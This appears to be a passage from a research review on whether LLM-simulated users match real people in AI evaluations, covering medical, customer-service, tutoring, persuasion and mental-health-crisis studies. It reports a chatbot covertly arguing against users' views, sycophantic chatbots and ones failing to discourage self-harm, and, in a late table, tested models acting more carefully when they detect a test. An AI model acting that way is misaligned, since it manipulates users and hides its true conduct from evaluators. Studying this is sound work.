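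The rest of the failure, another 34 points or more, occurred between the chatbots' suggestions and people's final lists. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. People's final lists were 38.7% correct, little better than choosing from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Some people had steered the conversation with narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. The chatbots could also be inconsistent. Two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, although only one of them mentioned that it had started suddenly. GPT-4o told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.

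These participants had the written scenario in front of them, so they too did not have to notice or remember symptoms, but they still left things out. People who are actually ill have to notice, remember and report their symptoms. But they know their own pain better than any scenario could describe it, and they have more reason to take care. Bean and colleagues note that their participants felt none of the urgency or stress of a real emergency. Their comparison therefore measures the simulator gap, and the success rate of natural users could be higher or lower than 34.5%.

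The numbers are also old, since data collection ended in October 2024 and none of the three chatbots is close to the current state of the art. A newer model may prompt users for the location of the pain, which would recover much of the information they leave out. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether people using them would do better. Their data give some reason for doubt, because in several cases a chatbot scored above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

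### Patients without medical knowledge

Bean and colleagues simulated patients with GPT-4o, using a prompt adapted from earlier medical research. They told the model that it was a patient with no medical knowledge and instructed it to use plain language and short messages and not to invent symptoms. Each simulated patient then consulted one of the three chatbots, ten times per scenario.

Simulated patients, like real ones, named a relevant condition less often than the chatbots did alone. A developer who ran the simulation would therefore have learned that conversation lowers performance on this task, but she would have put the drop at 34 points, when for people it was at least 60. She would have seen no drop for the choice of care, because simulated patients scored almost exactly what the chatbots scored by themselves.

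She would also have learned little about which scenarios people struggle with. For each chatbot, Bean and colleagues fitted a line that predicts people's success rate in a scenario from the simulated patients' rate. A slope of 1 would mean that when simulated patients score ten points higher on one scenario than on another, people do too. The slopes were 0.33, 0.31 and 0.20 for the choice of care, and −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01 for naming conditions.

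With only ten scenarios per chatbot, these slopes are imprecise, and most of the margins of error are 0.3 or more. The slopes for care also understate the match, because simulated patients' rates varied much more than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never. This difference in range makes the slopes shallow even if simulated patients and people find the same scenarios hard. It doesn't explain the results for conditions, where the slopes were practically zero.

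The all-or-nothing pattern is a reason for caution, because repeated runs of the same simulated patient leave out much the same things, while different people given the same scenario leave out different things. Running the same simulated patient more times therefore adds conversations but little variety.

### Customers on an easy setting

Customer service might seem safer to simulate, because the customer only has to pass on an order number and a wish. Zhou and colleagues still found a gap when they ran 165 τ-bench tasks with 451 people and with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 in every case. It succeeded with people 63.6% of the time and did better than that with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favorable. (It did worse with four models that developers had trained specifically to imitate users or people, but Zhou and colleagues put this down to those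 models' trouble in following the task instructions.)

To find out why, they compared the users' messages along four dimensions:

| Dimension | One of its measures | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Information pattern | Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |
| Clarification | Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
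| Error reaction | Messages that switch to another plan | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |

In one task, a customer named Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his details, the person playing him typed only his name and ZIP code. The agent failed to find the account, and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote the same details in full sentences and added that he didn't remember the order number, and that conversation took three turns.

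Simulated customers also put up with more. In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight booking. The human customer replied "Wrong reservation", then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, apologized, asked the agent to help find the right booking and told it to add three bags to the other one in the meantime. An agent that deals only with customers like this never has to recover from an angry or unhelpful reply.

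This seems to conflict with the WildChat results in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, where most simulators pushed back more often than people. The two studies differ in their measures and in their real users, who were paid role-players in one and natural users in the other. The subject of the dispute also differs. The WildChat users were arguing about claims, which a language model can check against facts learned in training. A τ-bench customer is dealing with poor service, and factual knowledge doesn't lead a model to simulate impatience with that. A simulated user may therefore be too critical of an assistant's facts and too tolerant of its conduct. If so, an evaluator who tests for both sycophancy and helpfulness would get errors in opposite directions.

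### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues combine their measurements into one score, the User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 to D4 are the four behavioral dimensions in the order of the table above. Each is an average over several measures, and each measure compares the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

Dice = 100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H)

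A model scores 100 on a measure when its rate equals the rate among people. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people, so it scores 2 × 7.3 / 21.9, or 67, on that measure. It scores only 7 on the rate of very short messages.

ECE is the calibration error that Seshadri and colleagues used, written as a fraction. Zhou and colleagues sort tasks by the agent's average success across all the simulators, so the grouping depends much less on lucky or unlucky runs with any single simulator. Eval is 100 minus the average distance between the simulator's and people's answers to the post-conversation survey, as a percentage of the scale. Comparing separate batches of participants with each other gives a human benchmark.

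| User | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | ECE | Eval | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other people | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 0.081 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (highest) | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 0.119 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 0.096 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 0.081 | 72.7 | 60.3 |

More capable models did not reliably score higher, except within OpenAI's GPT series.

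The index is useful as a warning, but the overall score can mislead someone choosing a simulator. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranks fourth from the bottom, mainly because of how it writes, yet its calibration error is as low as the error between batches of people. That makes it among the best choices in the study for an evaluator who only wants to know how often an agent will succeed.

It is also unclear how well the index captures writing, because it mostly counts words and patterns. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their measures of error reaction cover every message from the user, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. The word "instead" is one of the markers for a change of plan, but a participant used it in an opening request for the same luggage set "just in red instead", where no plan had changed. The examples of frustrated customers don't show how often the counts are right,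 because Zhou and colleagues picked them to illustrate the pattern.

The Dice formula can also make small differences look large, because it depends only on ratios. In a subset of 50 tasks, people asked for clarification in 0.8% of messages and one simulator never did. The simulator scores 0 on that measure, although the difference would hardly affect an agent.

One finding has independent support from a separate language model that rates formality, which classified 70% of a simulator's messages as formal, compared with 52% of people's. The difference in success rates doesn't depend on word counts either.

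The gap between simulated and real users may be even larger than this comparison shows, because the human conversations were filtered. Zhou and colleagues screened them with GPT-5 and kept only those that passed, based partly on whether the participant had followed the role and made a reasonable effort. When checked against 51 conversations that one of the researchers had labeled, GPT-5 wrongly rejected six of the 40 good ones. The people who behaved least like simulated customers were presumably the most likely to be rejected.

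### Ratings and a persona prompt that backfired

Simulated users also gave higher ratings in the survey. GPT-5.1 and the participants rated the same conversations, and GPT-5.1's score for how human the agent seemed was higher by 55% of the scale. Its overall score was higher by 18%, but it rated the agent's success at the task slightly lower than people did. The interface may explain a little of the difference, because participants could see traces of the agent's intermediate steps, and some complained that these made its replies long-winded.

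People also disagreed with τ-bench's scoring. They considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that scored 1. A customer who doesn't know that the agent changed the wrong record can still be satisfied, so neither people's judgment nor the automatic score is simply right. But an agent tuned to the automatic score will not necessarily satisfy customers.

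Zhou and colleagues then used what they had learned to try to improve a simulator, GPT-5-mini. On 50 tasks, they instructed it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Words that fall in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
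| Messages that express uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages that express emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The simulated customers became less polite and less forthcoming, as intended. But they also became twice as uncertain as people, and they expressed less emotion after being told to show more. The match in success rates got clearly worse. This was a small test of one prompt on one model, and a better prompt might succeed, but it shows that a simulator can become more lifelike in ways a reader would notice while predicting an agent's performance less accurately.

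An evaluator also can't correct for the "easy setting" by subtracting a fixed amount from every score. On τ-bench, Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent did better with people than with simulated users on the hardest tasks and worse on easier ones. The upward bias that Zhou and colleagues found is compatible with this, because it is an average over all tasks. The size of the bias also varies a good deal between simulators. A calibration error can't be smaller than the overall gap in success rates, so a simulator that inflates success by 14.2 points must have an error of at least 0.142. GPT-4o's error as a simulator was 0.096, so it can't have inflated average success by more than about 10 points.

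### The curse of knowledge

What a simulated user knows is harder to get right than how politely or patiently it talks. People who know an answer find it difficult to imagine not knowing it, an effect that economists call the curse of knowledge. Colin Camerer and two colleagues studied it in 1989. A language model playing a confused patient has the same difficulty, with far more knowledge to set aside than any one person has.

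Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, tested this with questions that have clear right answers. They used almost 72,000 answers from 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 to questions about short texts. In the half of the data used for testing, the pupils got 68.7% right. Six language models, prompted to answer as a typical fifth-grader who "may not always answer correctly", got between 95.6% and 98.5%. Almost all the simulated pupils also got nearly the same score. Random guessing came closer to the real spread of scores than any of the models did.

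Balog and Bakken removed the text instead of asking the model to forget it. The model first reads the text and writes down at most four facts. It then gets a fresh prompt containing only those facts and the question. This cut the error in the average score from 27.9 points to 3.7 for Llama 3.3 70B, and it also helped the other five models.

The simulated pupils matched the real pupils' average score but did not reliably get the same questions wrong. Balog and Bakken split the real pupils into two halves and found a correlation of 0.90 between the halves in how hard each question was. The correlation between real and simulated pupils was only 0.30, lower than the 0.41 for random guessing. Guessing probably did so well because both guessers and children do worse on questions with more options. In a variant where the model was shown the question first and then noted two facts, the correlation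 rose to 0.46, but the average was almost 24 points too high. Someone testing an AI tutor would want both the average and the question difficulty to match, because a tutor has to find out what a pupil hasn't understood.

The method also works only if the answer is in a text that the evaluator can remove. A simulated patient's medical knowledge is in the model itself, and a prompt cannot delete it.

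### Knowledge that slips through

A simulated user's first message can show knowledge that a real user wouldn't have yet. *The "Curse of Knowledge" in LLM Query Simulation* (Ma, Wanyan and colleagues, 2026) examines search queries written by people and by models. One task describes a friend who is worried about mad cow disease after a trip to the UK. A person might search for its symptoms in humans, but a model's query mentioned prion disease and two forms of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, terms the friend would learn only from reading the results.

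Ma and colleagues flagged a concept in a query as a likely leak if it appeared in neither the task description nor any human query but was prominent in the documents that answer the question. They flagged 7.4% of the meaningful concepts in 77,004 queries from eight models. Human annotators agreed that about 45% of a sample of flagged concepts required research. Another 45% were things people might know but probably wouldn't type at the start, and the task description already implied most of the rest.

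With an ordinary prompt, 33.5% of simulated queries contained at least one flagged concept. A prompt that explicitly forbade unsupported terms, with an example, lowered this to 20.7%. Generating many queries and keeping the cleanest worked much better, producing a query with no flagged concept for 99 of the 100 tasks. But the filter needs a large set of real queries for every task, about 108 on average here, and an evaluator who has those may not need the simulated ones. Language models can't replace people in the filtering. When Ma and colleagues asked six models to judge the concepts, the models labeled as common knowledge 16 to 32% of those that people had said required research.

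The leaks explained less than 2% of the variation in search systems' scores, so they made little difference to the overall evaluation. That is reassuring for search, where a user types a query and leaves. But in a conversation, a simulated patient who opens with the right technical term may let the chatbot skip all the questions it should have asked.

Simulated users can be influenced by knowledge they never claim to have, so asking them what they know won't expose the problem. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) told simulated survey respondents that they had never heard of certain obscure products, ingredients and organizations. The respondents never claimed to know them. Yet when the real item had a good reputation, they rated it 0.32 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 7, than an invented item with a similar name, such as "Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk.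 They rated household chemicals with known hazards 0.57 points lower than their invented counterparts.

Lee and colleagues had no human respondents to compare with. Someone who has never heard of psyllium husk might also prefer it to Psyllyer humb because it sounds more real. This explanation is less plausible for the chemicals, where the difference was in the opposite direction. The effect is small, but about as large as some of the differences between chatbots that evaluators try to detect.

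*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* also tested directly instructing GPT-6 Luna to use only the knowledge the user had shown and to react to whether the assistant agreed. Without the instruction, Luna pushed back 41 percentage points more often when a separate language model judged the assistant wrong than when that model judged it right. The instruction reduced this difference to 31 points. Almost all of the change came from cases in which the assistant endorsed a mistaken claim, where the rate at which Luna disputed its own supposed opinion fell from 57% to 41%. When the assistant wrongly challenged the user, Luna's pushback fell only from 54% to 52%.

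With this instruction, Luna now pushed back more after challenges than after endorsements, by about the same margin as real users. But the prompt had named the cue the study was measuring, so Luna may only have been following the instruction. Either way, the problem for sycophancy tests largely remained.

The simulator in *KnowSim* (2026) limits what the simulated user knows by keeping a record of what she understands and updating it during the conversation. With only a label such as "novice", the model has to infer her understanding again for every message. A novice who has just had something explained to her should no longer ask the same questions.

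## Stakes, time and choices that cost a simulated user nothing

The stakes of a choice are what the person making it stands to gain or lose, which is easy to confuse with how serious the scenario is. A study participant who reads about a brain hemorrhage and wrongly chooses self-care comes to no harm, while one who gives away 40p of a £1 bonus is 40p poorer. A simulated user has nothing to lose in either case.

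In Levitt and List's model, people's choices depend partly on the stakes. A simulated user has nothing to lose, so its choices can match people's only if its training text describes how people choose when they do. But much of what people write about their choices is a guess about what they would do, and those guesses are often wrong.

### What people say they would pay

Economists call the difference between hypothetical and real choices hypothetical bias. In one study in the review *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), the same consumers made both hypothetical and real choices about saffron, and were willing to pay more in the hypothetical setting. The ranking of consumers by how much they valued saffron still carried over to the real choices. The bias varies between products and methods. In a study of food, it was small when the researchers used real products.

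Suppose 40 of 100 people say they would buy a subscription after talking to one sales agent, and 30 of 100 say so after talking to another, but only 12 and 9 buy when the company charges their cards. The first agent still does better, but its lead shrinks from 10 percentage points to 3. A simulated customer's purchase is always hypothetical, so an evaluator has to find out whether the model's simulated purchase rate is closer to the 40% who say they would buy or the 12% who do.

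### Customers who spent their own money

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with real ones. A Chinese matchmaking service used a language model to sell to parents seeking a partner for an adult child. Of 2,790 conversations, 793 ended in a payment. At three points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real exchange so far and a profile of the parent, and asked for the parent's next message. Another language model then rated both the real and the simulated message as resisting (0), exploring (1), engaging (2), considering (3) or deciding (4).

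The depth bias is the simulated message's stage minus the real one's. When a parent wrote "Busy" and the simulator wrote "How much?", the bias was +3. The averages were:

| Simulator | Parents who did not pay | Parents who paid | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard persona | +0.40 | +0.09 | 0.30 |
| Persona told that it may lose interest | +0.10 | −0.19 | 0.29 |

Parents who did not pay resisted in 25.1% of their messages, but the standard simulator resisted in only 13.5% when writing in their place. It wrote as if considering a purchase in 40.1% of messages, compared with 21.9% for the parents. Telling the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient raised its resistance almost to the parents' level, but the difference between parents who paid and those who did not remained. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from non-buyers to buyers and that prompting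 cannot fix it.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because even a perfect simulator would show such a difference. Imagine 100 parents at the same point in identical conversations. Fifty write "Busy" (stage 0) and never pay, and fifty start considering the price (stage 3) and later pay. The simulator's only input is the conversation so far, which doesn't distinguish the two groups. A perfect simulator would therefore write "Busy" half the time and consider the price the other half, for an average stage of 1.5. Its bias would be +1.5 for the non-buyers and −1.5 for the buyers, a difference of 3, even though it reproduces the mix of messages exactly.

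A fairer measure is the average bias over all parents, about 28% of whom paid. It is about +0.31 for the standard simulator and about +0.02 for the instructed one. The standard simulator is too willing to go along with the sale, but a better prompt may correct much of this on average. Errors at particular moments can still cancel out in an average near zero, and the test of the instructed simulator used only 200 conversations.

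In Chen's most useful result for an evaluator, real parents were considering a purchase in 45% of their messages after a sales pitch, compared with 75% for the standard simulated parents. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A developer using these simulated parents to compare a pushy agent with a patient one would therefore overestimate how much pushiness helps with real customers.

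The study covers a single service, and nobody checked the stage labels by hand. Chen compared messages only at points where the real parent had written one, so the comparison leaves out the moment when a parent stops answering. It also doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, because the parents differed from the simulator in many ways besides having money to lose.

### Privacy attitudes and privacy choices

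Security and privacy research has long distinguished what people say from what they do. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes*, turned 15 human studies into SP-ABCBench, a benchmark with 4 tests of attitudes, 11 of behavior and 15 of coherence. The coherence tests measure whether attitudes, traits and intentions are related as they are in people. Twelve language models, given only the demographics of the people they were simulating, averaged 65.9 out of 100 on attitudes and 56.1 on behavior.

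It would be natural to infer that actions are harder to simulate than opinions, but the two scores come from different formulas. An attitude score falls as the simulated average moves away from the human one. A behavior score depends on r, how many times as common the behavior is in one condition as in the other. When r is between 1 and 100,

score = 50 + 50 · ln(r) / ln(100).

This formula does not include the size of the human effect. If people disclose secrets 1.4 times as often on a casual website as on a formal one, a simulation with the same ratio scores 54, while one that exaggerates the ratio to 20 scores 83. An average of 56 could therefore come from simulations that match modest human effects quite well.

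The behavior the benchmark measures is also hypothetical. In one of the original experiments, people held an untraceable $10 gift card and could swap it for a trackable one worth $12. The simulated participants only read about the cards and chose an option.

The raw answers are more informative than the scores. In one test, a website asks for personal details, with or without a visible link to its privacy policy. Simulated users whose personas described their general attitude to privacy gave false details in at least 99 of 100 cases, with or without the link. When the personas were written for the situation, the number fell from 100 without the link to 21 with it, which Li and colleagues describe as close to the published effect. Yet the general personas had the best attitude scores of the four types tested and the situational ones had the worst, so a developer who chose personas by how well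 their opinions matched people's would have picked simulated users who ignore the link.

### Persuasion in one conversation and over eight weeks

Whether a chatbot can change people's beliefs or get them to act is itself a safety question. Results vary widely even among studies of real people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion through donations. Participants had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21.3p more than a control group that had chatted about something else. Those who talked to professional canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the same charity, gave 6.6p more than the control group. The donations were real, but they were at most £1 each and came from money people had only just received.

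About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. In the same project's experiments on political opinions, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 people used for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end some of these users had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

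The covert arguments moved support for a basic income by about 1 percentage point, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. It would be wrong to conclude that a long campaign works less well than a short one, because the two conditions differed in much more than length:

| | Covert, over eight weeks | Open, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Who encountered the topic | 60% of the group | Everyone, by design |
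| Place in the conversation | A passing mention | The main subject |
| Median words in sentences naming the policy | 54 per conversation | 212 |
| Perceived as trying to persuade | Slightly more than the control | Far more than the control |
| When opinions were measured | Often long after the last mention | Immediately afterwards |

On a more precise three-question scale, the effects were 0.034 standard deviations for the covert arguments and 0.36 for the open one. Velez and colleagues estimate that the covert effect was 0.068 among people who heard the arguments because of their assignment, and 0.14 among those whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic within a day of the final survey. Exposure and timing seem to explain part of the gap, although the last group was not randomly chosen. The difference between a passing mention and a sustained argument probably explains much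 of the rest.

An earlier test on the same platform supports this. When researchers paid participants to discuss social media, a chatbot that presented it favorably moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations compared with a balanced one, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. But no group had eight weeks of open persuasion or a single covert mention, so the study can't isolate the effect of duration.

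A simulated user whose prompt tells it to discuss basic income can at best reproduce the 21-point condition, and can't show how rarely the subject comes up. The covert chatbot raised it in only 3.4% of conversations, even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that steered them towards economics. To estimate the effect on a whole population, an evaluator needs usage records as well as a simulator. Even the 1-point figure comes from paid participants who knew they were in a study, so it may not hold for ordinary users.

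### Simulated listeners

Two studies compare simulated and human persuasion more directly. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics, before and after reading three Reddit comments on each. Six language models then simulated every participant. When the models were given each participant's real starting view, five of the six showed no systematic error in the average final view. When they had to generate the starting view themselves, all six failed.

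Even with the right starting views, simulated people changed their minds more often than real people but by less each time. They also failed to predict which comments real people found convincing. The average view can be the same whether many people shift a little or a few change sides, but votes are likely to change only in the second case.

Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, tested whether simulated listeners respond to the quality of an argument. They compared five advanced models with a script that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The script was the second most persuasive of the six against an ordinary simulated listener. In one case, GPT-5 argued against government censorship of the internet, and the listener's belief stayed at 3%. The script's repeated sentence moved it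 to 92%, the opposite of what the script was arguing for.

The script came last against a new simulator that tracks a listener's related beliefs and updates them by explicit rules. That ranking seems closer to how people would respond, but no people heard the script. When Moore and colleagues compared the simulators with real participants' final beliefs, the new one's error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the ordinary one's was 0.145. The experiment shows that the choice of simulator can decide which persuader looks best, but it doesn't show which simulator is right.

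### How evaluators build users in crisis

Comparing simulated users with real people who are suicidal, delusional or emotionally dependent on a chatbot would risk causing those people the harm being tested for, so evaluators have to base the simulated users on other evidence.

Clinicians usually write the profiles. Weilnhammer and colleagues used profiles written by three psychiatrists, and say their simulated users approximate clinical presentations but have not been calibrated against real patients. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians also decided what to vary in each scenario, such as how much a teenager reveals or whether they accept an offer of help. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses descriptions from a study of distress on social media to move its simulated users through four phases, from casual conversation to thoughts of self-harm or harming others, but acknowledges that real distress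 can rise and fall over short periods.

### Checks by clinicians

The 27 clinicians in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues rated the realism of exchanges at 4.15 out of 5 on average. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports lower ratings for the simulated users in VERA-MH, which tests how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Clinicians gave them 3.43 for how they presented their problems and 2.89 for how they communicated. One reason may be that these clinicians read whole conversations, whereas the others rated single exchanges. Some raters noticed that the simulated users repeated themselves, which is hard to see in one exchange.

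Bentley and colleagues also checked whether the simulated users followed their prompts, which specified a level of suicide risk and a low, moderate or high willingness to disclose it. Clinicians' ratings matched the intended risk 71.6% of the time, and nearly all the mismatched ratings were lower than intended. Their ratings matched the intended disclosure only 36.5% of the time, barely more often than random guessing among three levels would.

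That is a serious weakness, because a chatbot is most likely to miss the danger in someone who only hints at it. If the simulated user says too much, the chatbot can pass without having to pick up on hints. The scoring is more reliable than the simulated users. When a language model scored the chatbots' safety, its agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

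*VERA-MH* (2026) warns that clinicians rating the realism of simulated conversations may compare them with talk therapy, although people are usually much more direct with chatbots. Comparing simulated patients with data from real respondents can reveal errors that a reader would miss. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared simulated answers to the PHQ-9, a nine-question test for depression, with those of real respondents who had the same total score. It found differences in the individual answers that the distribution of total scores did not reveal.

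### Real transcripts and longer conversations

Some people who have been through such a crisis have shared their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyzes about 391,000 messages from 19 users, or about 20,000 each. Weilnhammer and colleagues stopped their simulated conversations after at most ten turns, and Bentley and colleagues after twenty.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used records from 18 of these users to test newer chatbots. It gave each chatbot a real conversation up to one of the user's messages and scored the reply. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and this rose to 41.1% when they were given 350 more messages of earlier conversation. A short simulated conversation could therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is for its heaviest users.

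Replaying transcripts has its own biases. The user's messages are real, but they respond to the old chatbot, so the test can't measure how that person would have reacted to the new reply. The researchers also picked passages in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. GPT-4o had written at least 64% of the original replies, and 86% of all original replies showed delusion-related behavior. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the rate was 50%. Some of the apparent improvement in newer models must therefore come from this selection.

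Emotional dependence takes longer to develop than any of these tests last, but researchers can study its milder forms in volunteers. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to use either the companion chatbot Replika or word games for three weeks, and followed up four weeks later. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the study had 183 participants and that the word games were more habit-forming than Replika. A simulated user can write that it can't live without its companion, but it has no life outside the test in which to keep using the app or stop, so these simulations can measure whether a chatbot encourages dependence but not whether people become dependent.

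### The case for testing with them anyway

Bentley and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week show signs of a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. If a developer doesn't test a new model on simulated users in crisis, real users will be the first to encounter its failures.

Some failures also don't depend on how the user would react. A chatbot that describes suicide methods to someone who sounds suicidal has done something wrong even if a real person would have left the chat. The evaluator only needs to show that a real person could plausibly have sent the messages that led to the response. Clinicians can judge whether such messages are plausible better than they can judge how often people send them.

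Simulation also allows experiments that would be indefensible with real patients because they require letting a harmful conversation continue. Weilnhammer and colleagues took conversations in which a chatbot had just given a seriously concerning reply and continued each one twice, once from the original reply and once from a safer version. The chatbots' later replies were less concerning after the safer version, and the difference was still there five turns later.

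A formal model can show that a mechanism is possible without testing real people. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulated users who update their beliefs by the rules of probability but don't realize that the chatbot flatters them. These users still fell into delusional spirals, and did so more often as sycophancy increased, so a spiral doesn't require an irrational user. The model's settings were plausible guesses, so it can't be used to estimate how many people are at risk.

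Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because real patients vary more than 30 profiles can. That is reasonable for the kinds of failure they found, but not for how often failures happen, since their simulated users had instructions to provoke failures.

Chatbot rankings may also depend on which models play the user and the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best score for concerning behavior, 1.02 on a scale from 1 to 10, when it also played the user and another Claude model, Opus 4.5, judged the conversations. Its score rose to 1.90 when GPT-5 played both roles. That was still better than the runner-up's 3.02, but the runner-up had been tested only with the Claude pair. To establish the ranking, the researchers would have to test every chatbot with both pairs.

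## Scrutiny and who knows that it is a test

Scrutiny is the last of Levitt and List's four factors. In the experiments they discussed, only the participants could notice that someone was studying them. In an evaluation of an AI system, the tested model can notice too, and so can a language model that plays the user. They pick up on different things, and their reactions bias the result in different ways:

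| Who reacts | What gives the test away | How behavior may shift | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participant | The consent form, the payment, hints about the hypothesis | More diligent, better behaved, closer to what the researcher seems to want | Usually favors the hypothesis, but can work against it |
| Simulated user | A familiar experimental design, or a hypothesis in the prompt | Gives the textbook answer | Reproduces the expected effect whether or not people show it |
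| Tested model | Implausible users, inconsistent tool results, dramatic scenarios | More careful in what looks like a test of its conduct, less careful if nobody seems real | Understates or overstates misbehavior |

### People who know they are in a study

People in a study often try to work out what the researcher hopes to find and then act accordingly. Economists call the resulting change in behavior an experimenter demand effect. An observation effect, or Hawthorne effect, is a change that happens simply because someone is watching.

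The economists de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, write a(ζ) for what a person would do in situation ζ if pleasing the researcher didn't matter, and aᴸ(ζ) for what the person does in the study. The demand effect is the difference between them. When an experiment compares situation 1 with situation 0, demand distorts the treatment effect by

[aᴸ(ζ₁) − a(ζ₁)] − [aᴸ(ζ₀) − a(ζ₀)].

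Demand effects bias a comparison only if they are stronger in one condition than in the other. Suppose a study compares an agreeable chatbot with a candid one, and participants suspect that the researcher wants them to correct their mistakes. If the candid chatbot's objections make this easier to guess, its users will try harder to correct themselves, and the study will exaggerate the benefit of candor.

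Researchers can't observe a(ζ), the undistorted behavior, but they can put bounds on it. De Quidt and colleagues told some participants that they expected people to give, work or invest more than usual, and told others that they expected less. If these messages are stronger than the hints in an ordinary study, a(ζ) lies between the behavior of the two groups. Across 11 standard tasks and about 19,000 online participants, the groups differed by an average of 0.13 standard deviations. When the researchers asked participants to choose higher or lower as a favor, the difference rose to 0.6.

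Whether 0.13 is small depends on the effect under study. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations and the covert arguments by 0.034. A demand effect of 0.13 could not explain all of the open conversation's effect, but it would be several times larger than the effect of the covert arguments.

Other evidence makes the direction less certain. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025) reports that telling participants the hypothesis changed what they believed about the study but not how they behaved. *A meta-analysis of the impact and heterogeneity of explicit demand characteristics* pooled 252 effects from 52 studies and found an average shift of 0.21 standard deviations towards the hypothesis. However, its prediction interval for a new effect runs from 0.46 against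 the hypothesis to 0.89 in favor, so an evaluator can't correct for the shift by subtracting a standard amount.

Observation effects can be much larger. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where an electronic system measured how often staff cleaned their hands when they should have. The rate was 70.6% while a human observer was also recording and 40.3% over full days without an observer. Some of that difference may come from night shifts or busier hours, but staff also cleaned their hands more reliably when a person was watching.

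Paid participants in a chatbot study also know that a researcher will read what they type, which may make them more patient and polite than ordinary users.

### Simulators that recognize the experiment

A language model has no reason to fear a researcher's disapproval, but its training data includes many published experiments and their results. If it recognizes an experiment's design, it may write the responses one would expect from those results.

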